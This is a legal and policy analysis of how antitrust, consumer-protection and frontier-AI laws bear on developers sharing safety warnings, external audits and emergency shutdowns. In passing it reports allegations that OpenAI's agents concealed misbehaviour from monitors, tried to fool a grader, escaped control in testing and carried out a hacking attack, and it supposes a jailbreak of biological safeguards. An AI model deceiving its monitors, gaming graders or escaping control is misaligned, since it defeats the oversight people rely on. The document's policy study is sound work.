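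### One flaw, three messages

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the earlier example, finds a way of phrasing requests that defeats the biological safeguards on its model Heron. Larkfield expects the method to work on its five rivals' models too.

In the first version, Larkfield sends the rivals the method, its success rate and a suggested fix. A court would ask whether this reduced competition, and it is hard to see how it could. The rivals learn nothing about Larkfield's prices or plans, and their customers get safer products. Larkfield's position would be more awkward if it warned only the large developers, because a small one with the same flaw could complain that the scheme put it at a disadvantage.

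In the second version, Larkfield adds that it will release Heron 2 in September instead of July. The rivals don't need the date to repair their safeguards, so a court would ask why Larkfield sent it and what they did with it. A rival that had been hurrying to launch before July could now slow down, and customers would wait longer for both products. If several rivals then moved their launches to September, plaintiffs would argue that Larkfield had made an offer and the others had accepted it.

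In the third version, all six companies agree to hold back their new models until everyone has fixed the flaw. This is an agreement to limit output, which a court could condemn per se. Felstead considers it somewhat more defensible for each company to contract separately with a shared auditor that decides when to pause. But one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

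The first version can also look like the third, because all five rivals might separately decide to delay if the flaw is serious. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting an actual agreement, because companies often behave alike for independent reasons. Each rival should therefore decide alone and record its reasons at the time. Safeguards that failed a retest are a good reason to delay, and a memo written that week is much more convincing evidence of that reason than testimony two years later.

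### The chatbot subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, reducing the value of a subscription.

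The plaintiffs say the agreement mostly took place in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, they say the coordination began with the July statement by employees of the leading companies. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

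The plaintiffs' strongest argument, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, is that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers. The plaintiffs will find it harder to show that the companies decided anything together. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination he wanted would need government support, which suggests that he didn't think he had a deal. Hassabis said the details still needed work. Several chief executives agreeing with an essay seems a weak basis for a conspiracy claim, unless the plaintiffs find something more specific in private messages.

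The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

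Even a weak antitrust case can frighten a company, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had reduced the value of 10 million $20-a-month subscriptions by 5% for a year. The loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one defendant. A warning about a safeguard failure would not cause such a loss. But the subscribers are already using a public statement about safety as evidence, so company lawyers will probably worry about how a private log of warnings would look in court.

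### Does anyone need a waiver?

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. To enable them, the government wouldn't have to take part, but it would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversation. Altman thought safety work need not wait for a waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and saw no need for a waiver to let the three talk about it.

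Amodei and Altman disagree less than it seems. Altman was talking about giving outsiders confidence in OpenAI's safety work, much of which a company can do alone, and he is right that warnings need not wait. Amodei also wanted rivals to agree on limits to the rate of progress, which resembles Larkfield's third message. He is right that such an agreement carries serious legal risk.

Regulators reacted coolly to calls for an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave his personal view that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were asking for protection from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos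 de la IA* reports that he offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said in mid-September that none had asked. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Such an exemption would go well beyond a waiver for certain conversations.

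In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One expert said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a statute. Only one of the experts quoted was open to an exemption, for explicit coordination.

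Guidance tells companies when the federal agencies will leave them alone, but it doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that courts may still find it persuasive. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia have told the federal agencies that they oppose exceptions for particular industries and want close attention to information sharing, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

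A company can also request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched these letters in July 2026, then in August withdrew one it had issued in 1987. A letter is therefore not a permanent guarantee, but that one lasted 39 years, and AI developers would welcome assurance for the next two or three.

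### The precedent in cybersecurity

American companies already warn competitors about hackers under rules written for that purpose. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement covered technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to block it, but not prices, output, customers or business plans. Larkfield's first message fits this model well, but its second does not.

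Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share threat information with the government and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, with each other. The law protects them from liability and includes an antitrust exemption, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Unlike guidance, a statutory exemption also protects companies against private lawsuits.

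The law expired on 30 September 2025, returned in November, and lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). Congress then renewed it retroactively. A further stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but Senator Rand Paul wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

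Warnings that companies sent before a lapse would still be protected. Mayer Brown (2025) gave this advice when the law first expired, and pointed companies to the 2014 statement as a guide for new exchanges. Still, a company that has promised to send a warning within 24 hours shouldn't first have to check whether Congress has renewed the law.

The law probably covers only some AI warnings. A method of making a model attack computer networks looks like threat information, but evidence that a model deceives its overseers, or helps novices make a biological weapon, probably doesn't qualify. The defence bill would add a definition of AI to the law, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the AI provisions the article describes are still about cybersecurity.

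Congress could broaden the cyber law's antitrust protection to cover warnings about dangerous capabilities and safeguard failures, but not agreements to delay anything. This would be much narrower than the exemption most of the Chamber's experts opposed. The Chamber signed the letter asking Congress to extend the cyber law, so American business apparently accepts an antitrust exemption for technical warnings.

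### Europe

EU law reaches further than Section 1 in that the European Commission can pursue companies for a "concerted practice" or an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement, Mayer Brown reports. It can pursue a developer that merely receives a rival's confidential plans and doesn't object, as well as the sender. Larkfield's second message would therefore be riskier in Europe, and its recipients should reply in writing that they don't want release dates. The first message should be fairly safe there too, since it contains no commercial plans.

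### Clauses that lower the risk

The commitment should first limit warnings to the hazard, the evidence, the systems that may be affected and possible fixes, and exclude prices, customers, costs, release dates and training plans. One of the triggers proposed earlier, the speed of a company's AI research, is difficult to share under this limit because rivals could use it to estimate when the company's next model will arrive. Developers should send that figure to a government body or publish it instead of sharing it privately with each other.

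An intermediary can receive the full report of a flaw, remove the commercial details and pass on the rest, but using one doesn't make an exchange lawful. In February 2026 the UK's competition authority opened an investigation into suspected information sharing among hotel chains through a shared data company. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes an American case about shared pricing software in which the appeals court stressed allegations about non-public data and common recommendations. The intermediary should therefore never tell developers when to release a model or recommend that they all wait, though it can tell them what the flaw is and how to test for it.

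Developers that receive a warning can tell each other whether they have the same flaw, but each should decide on its own what to do about its products. The state attorneys general would allow a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate collaboration, and a short period of secrecy about an unfixed flaw should qualify. Developers should hold any talks about pacing separately and keep separate records of them, so that a warning never looks like part of a bargain over release dates.

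Sending urgent warnings to every exposed developer, including start-ups, would also answer much of Ferguson's complaint, because a scheme that gives newcomers free safety information is unlikely to be an attempt to keep them out.

Publishing the rules has a legal advantage. The state attorneys general worry about collaborations that leave buyers knowing less than sellers, and published rules would at least show customers what the companies tell each other. Lawyers could approve a standard form in advance, so nobody has to wait for legal advice during an emergency. The developers could then send both to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter before they have anything to warn about.

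## Who can enforce these commitments?

State attorneys general and the European Commission can enforce some of these commitments. But no American state will require developers to accept an outside audit until 2028, and the main American and European laws on frontier AI don't require developers to warn their rivals.

### The White House Accord

All the largest American developers have signed the weakest instrument, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments at length. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It will also work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent committee of its board receive all the resulting reports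 and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

At first the agreement had no dates either. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies and the administration agreed on 3 December. By the end of December, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By the end of January, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

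Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that starts next summer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, so the six audits might examine different things. The White House's list doesn't require a company to name its auditor or publish the terms. The four commitments don't include a promise to warn anyone outside the company.

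The deadlines are still useful because they are public and specific. On 1 January a journalist can ask each company which firm it hired and what that firm will see, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

### When a public promise becomes a legal one

A voluntary promise can gain legal force once a company publishes it, because US federal and state laws forbid companies to deceive their customers. If a developer announced that its evaluators could read every monitoring alert and then hid half of them, a consumer-protection agency could argue that the announcement was deceptive.

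The agency would normally have to show that the statement was specific enough to be misleading and that it mattered to customers. Showing that it mattered could be difficult, since few people choose a chatbot because of who audits it. Hospitals and banks might, so a promise in sales material for businesses would be easier to enforce than one in a chief executive's essay.

The Federal Trade Commission is responsible for enforcing these commitments at the federal level. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the Accord's deadlines. He is well placed to notice a broken promise, but he would have to act against companies that his own administration has told to police themselves. State attorneys general seem more willing to act. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on the public, under the state's law on deceptive and unfair practices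 and other laws, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In August, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Altman that the Hugging Face attack might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026).

Investors have a separate route under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, which lets shareholders sue over a false statement or misleading half-truth that mattered to the share price. The rule covers private companies too, but Anthropic's stock market listing has given the company many more investors who could sue and a daily share price for measuring their losses.

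In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't break this part of the rule. Courts also tend to dismiss complaints about vague corporate optimism, known as "puffery". If Anthropic falsely published that METR could see all its monitoring alerts, shareholders who lost money when the truth came out would have a plausible case. Their case would be much weaker if Anthropic had written that it "values rigorous external review", and they would probably have no case if it had written nothing.

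These rules give developers more reason to write vaguely. The best remedy is a law that requires them to disclose certain facts, so that leaving those facts out is also a violation.

Contract law offers limited help. An evaluator arrangement is a contract, so METR could in principle sue Anthropic for removing a finding in breach of the agreement. But METR may be reluctant to sue because it wants to be invited back, and it would struggle to show a financial loss because it takes no fee. The public usually can't sue because it isn't a party to the agreement.

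A public body can be a party to a binding agreement with a developer, though. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays a Politico report that OpenAI signed such an agreement with the state when it restructured in 2025. The agreement includes security commitments and an internal committee that reviews each model's safety. Large customers could similarly write a developer's published evaluation terms into their purchase contracts, with a refund if the terms prove false.

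### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The suit is the first big test of whether general laws cover a frontier developer's safety practices. Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests models. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people.

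The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", despite the company's safety promises. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

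California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

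METR's investigators spent six days on one incident, within a scope that OpenAI had agreed to. An attorney general with a subpoena can ask about every incident. An attorney general's power also has limits, since Bonta's office complains that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. But a company that refuses a subpoena can end up in front of a judge, whereas it risks only some bad publicity by refusing an evaluator.

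OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major laboratory has found. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. Other companies' incidents may show the problem is common, but they wouldn't excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

The nuisance claim is the riskier of the two. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to the sale of opioids, but a California appeals court accepted a nuisance claim in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint. Bonta therefore has a better chance in California than he would in many other states.

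The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If a million users saw a misleading statement and the court counted each user as a violation, the total would be $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct.

A court order could matter more than either sum. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the suit would force OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure test environments. If OpenAI broke such an order, the state could ask the judge to punish it for contempt, without bringing a new case about whether a promise was deceptive.

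### The binding rules

As of September 2026, no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). Three states have passed their own laws, and the EU has a broader one. The table compares these laws as of December 2026.

| Law | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting incidents | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
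|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Companies must describe how they use third parties; no duty to use any | 15 days; 24 hours if someone may be about to die or be seriously injured | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same emergencies | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
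| Illinois, SB 315 (mostly from January 2028) | Independent audit every year | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same emergencies | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The Act requires testing; signatories of the Code also promise outside evaluation, with exceptions | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

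Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three state laws follow the same template. The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The computing threshold has a weakness, because a developer that learned to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power would fall outside the laws.

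The laws support outside evaluation mainly by making companies keep their own promises. New York requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, describe "in detail" how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and comply with the framework. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a developer can be fined for violating its own framework. If a developer's framework gave its evaluators a right to publish, the state could therefore enforce that right.

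A developer could respond by writing a weaker framework. New York allows it to change the text as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer can therefore still weaken its commitments, but it is harder to do so without anyone noticing.

New York's rule on redactions is better than many agreements that evaluators have signed. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an attorney general who suspected that a redaction hid something embarrassing could ask for the original.

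The same text forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's August risk report would be a hard case under such a rule, because Anthropic expressed less confidence in the private version than in the public one that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. A regulator would have to decide whether leaving out that doubt made the public statement misleading.

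Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, and New York and Illinois don't let private citizens sue under their laws either. People outside government can still publicly accuse companies of violations. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its latest model release, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group could make the claim because companies have to publish their frameworks.

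The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories promise to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a good deal because the field of evaluators is small. Developers that haven't signed, such as Meta, must demonstrate compliance to the Commission in some other way.

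The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. No American regulator has this power under these state laws. The regulator chooses the evaluator, which is close to the arrangement that worked for Gujarat's factories.

### Illinois's audits and California's auditors

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check that they comply with their safety frameworks. They must publish a redacted summary, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the audit reports, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*.

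This covers whether the company does what it says, a question OpenAI's November pilot left out. But an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed a very weak framework. The developer also still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial.

California has taken the opposite approach by regulating auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Under AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law will have to register. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not review their own earlier work. They must also keep their records for ten years and state the limitations of the audit in their reports.

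An auditor also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. That covers people who move from the developer to the auditor, but not evaluators who hope for a job at the developer.

Registration becomes compulsory in 2029, but Newsom has ordered the state to finish its main work on the registry by 1 December 2027 (Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*).

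A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit by one of these organisations will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers a reason to hire an auditor, but it might also lead them to look for the most lenient one, so a court should ask what the auditor was allowed to see before giving the audit any weight.

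### What counts as an incident?

A 72-hour deadline is useful only if the law counts the event as an incident. New York's definition of a "critical safety incident" has four parts, and California's is much the same:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
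- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and fell far below the law's catastrophe threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth part of the definition might have applied, since many of the agents were trying to fool a grader, and OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed its wording. In his September order, Newsom asked experts to add loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition, which suggests that his office doubted whether the existing one was enough.

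If criminals stole a frontier model's weights but hadn't yet hurt anyone with them, the theft alone wouldn't be a critical safety incident under the first part, even though a warning would be most valuable then. An early-warning commitment triggered by the theft itself would apply much sooner.

New York and Illinois have one rule that applies before any harm occurs. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's current guidance allows a further 30 days after the quarter ends, so the state might not receive a summary of an early January assessment until the end of April. That is too slow for a warning, but the summaries could help officials notice a trend.

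The states can share these reports only in limited ways. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies, but they are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. From 2028, the office will publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. A rival with the same flaw would learn of it only from that report, if at all. The office should also be able to send other developers urgent protective advice.

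California may soon tighten its rules. In November, Newsom's experts recommended cutting the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and expanding the incidents that companies must report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They also want the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers.

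### Are the fines large enough?

The state fines are probably too small to persuade a large developer to make an expensive disclosure. In the earlier example about early warnings, a developer saved $20 million by keeping quiet. A $1 million fine would leave it $19 million better off, even if the state were certain to find out. The fines would exceed the saving only if the state proved eight separate violations, one at $1 million and seven at $3 million.

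The European maximum is much higher. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $300 million. If the Commission had only a one-in-four chance of discovering the violation and always imposed the full fine, the expected cost would be $75 million, well above the $20 million saving. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the real difference is smaller, but a maximum set as a percentage of revenue at least grows with the company.

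American companies have other reasons to comply. If a developer were found to have lied to a state about a catastrophic risk, the finding would help shareholders and injured customers in their own lawsuits, and the developer could lose contracts. States could still easily strengthen the laws by tying the maximum fine to revenue, as the EU does.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois bill, and the state House passed it 110 to 0. The main opposition came from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) quotes a TechNet representative as saying that the law would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards or certification.

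TechNet has a point about judgements of risk, since two competent auditors could disagree about whether a model is safe. But Illinois mainly asks auditors whether a company followed its own framework. An auditor can usually establish from the records such facts as whether the company ran a promised test before release, or whether anyone read the monitoring alerts.

There may also be too few auditors. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. The accountants could check records, but they would be much less useful for finding out whether a model was hiding an ability. A law that had developers use accountants for everything might produce orderly records while the models went untested. Illinois has until 2028 to specify which parts of the work need a technical specialist.

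Critics also complain that a patchwork of state laws is a burden. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the Trump administration wants federal legislation in place of state rules. Companies must track different deadlines and report to different offices, but the laws share most of their definitions, and a developer that followed the strictest one would comply with most of the others. The extra tracking and reporting is a small expense for a company with over $500 million in revenue, and companies below that threshold avoid the heaviest duties, including the audit.

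Compulsory audits could also displace better voluntary ones. If an annual compliance check satisfied the law, a developer under commercial pressure might stop giving METR an office. Legislators could reduce this risk by accepting an embedded evaluator's work as part of the audit, provided the evaluator met the same independence rules.

### Employees and insurers

Attorneys general depend on someone telling them that a published statement is false, and employees are often the only people who know. All three American sources of liability (consumer, securities and AI safety law) work much better if employees can report false statements.

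SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report serious risks. Illinois will forbid developers from punishing covered employees who report safety concerns to regulators, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers there will also have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it. For securities violations, the federal regulator can pay a whistleblower 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million.

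Hunton's summary of the Illinois law mentions reports to regulators but not conversations with evaluators. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. A law that covers only reports to the authorities might not protect an employee in that position, who may not think anything illegal has happened and just wants the evaluator to look at the right log. Legislators could fix this by extending protection to what employees tell a developer's appointed evaluator.

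California's experts would extend protection to contractors and former employees. Depending on the wording, that protection might also cover embedded evaluators, who work in the company's offices but aren't its staff.

Insurers could apply pressure without waiting for a violation. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect boilers before insuring them, because it would have to pay if they exploded. An insurer covering a frontier developer could demand an evaluator's unredacted report and charge more if the evaluator had little access. SB 813 gives the insurer another reason to do so, since a state-approved audit may help the developer in court.

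Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, but there is little comparable experience with AI agents. An insurer also caps its payouts, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times the cap or a thousand times. Insurance is therefore more promising for ordinary break-ins and data leaks than for catastrophes. It also would not constrain a developer that chose to go uninsured, unless the law required cover, as American law does for nuclear power stations.

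### Who could stop a model?

Most of these laws punish a company after a dangerous event. Several proposals would let a government intervene before or during one, and they differ mainly in who has to prove what.

A bill that Anthropic circulated confidentially in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, would place the highest burden of proof on the government. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

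Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from an official with a grudge or a political motive, but "imminent" is a hard standard to meet. If a government knew only what METR found in the spring, that agents could plausibly start running undetected, it would have good reason to worry but would probably lose in court. It would also depend on the developer for most of its evidence.

One of Amodei's five principles for legislation would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successor. To enforce this, the government would need to prove only that the model was much more capable and that the company hadn't waited. That is easier than proving a catastrophic risk, although companies would argue about what "much more capable" means. His call for public incident reports also goes further than New York's law, which keeps the reports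 confidential.

California's experts recommend that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. Under their proposals, the state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers would have to show in advance that they can shut their models down. Legislators could begin turning these recommendations into bills only when they returned on 7 December.

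The EU already has a version of this power. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. These remedies suit models on the market better than models that a company uses only internally, and the Hugging Face attack began during internal use.

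An official who can act alone will sometimes be wrong, and shutting down a widely used model without good reason would hurt the hospitals and businesses that rely on it. Waiting for a full court hearing could be worse, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about two and a half days. A reasonable compromise would let a named official order a 72-hour halt based on a credible incident report and require a judge's approval to extend it. An embedded evaluator could tell the judge what the developer's records show, if their agreement lets the evaluator speak to a court.
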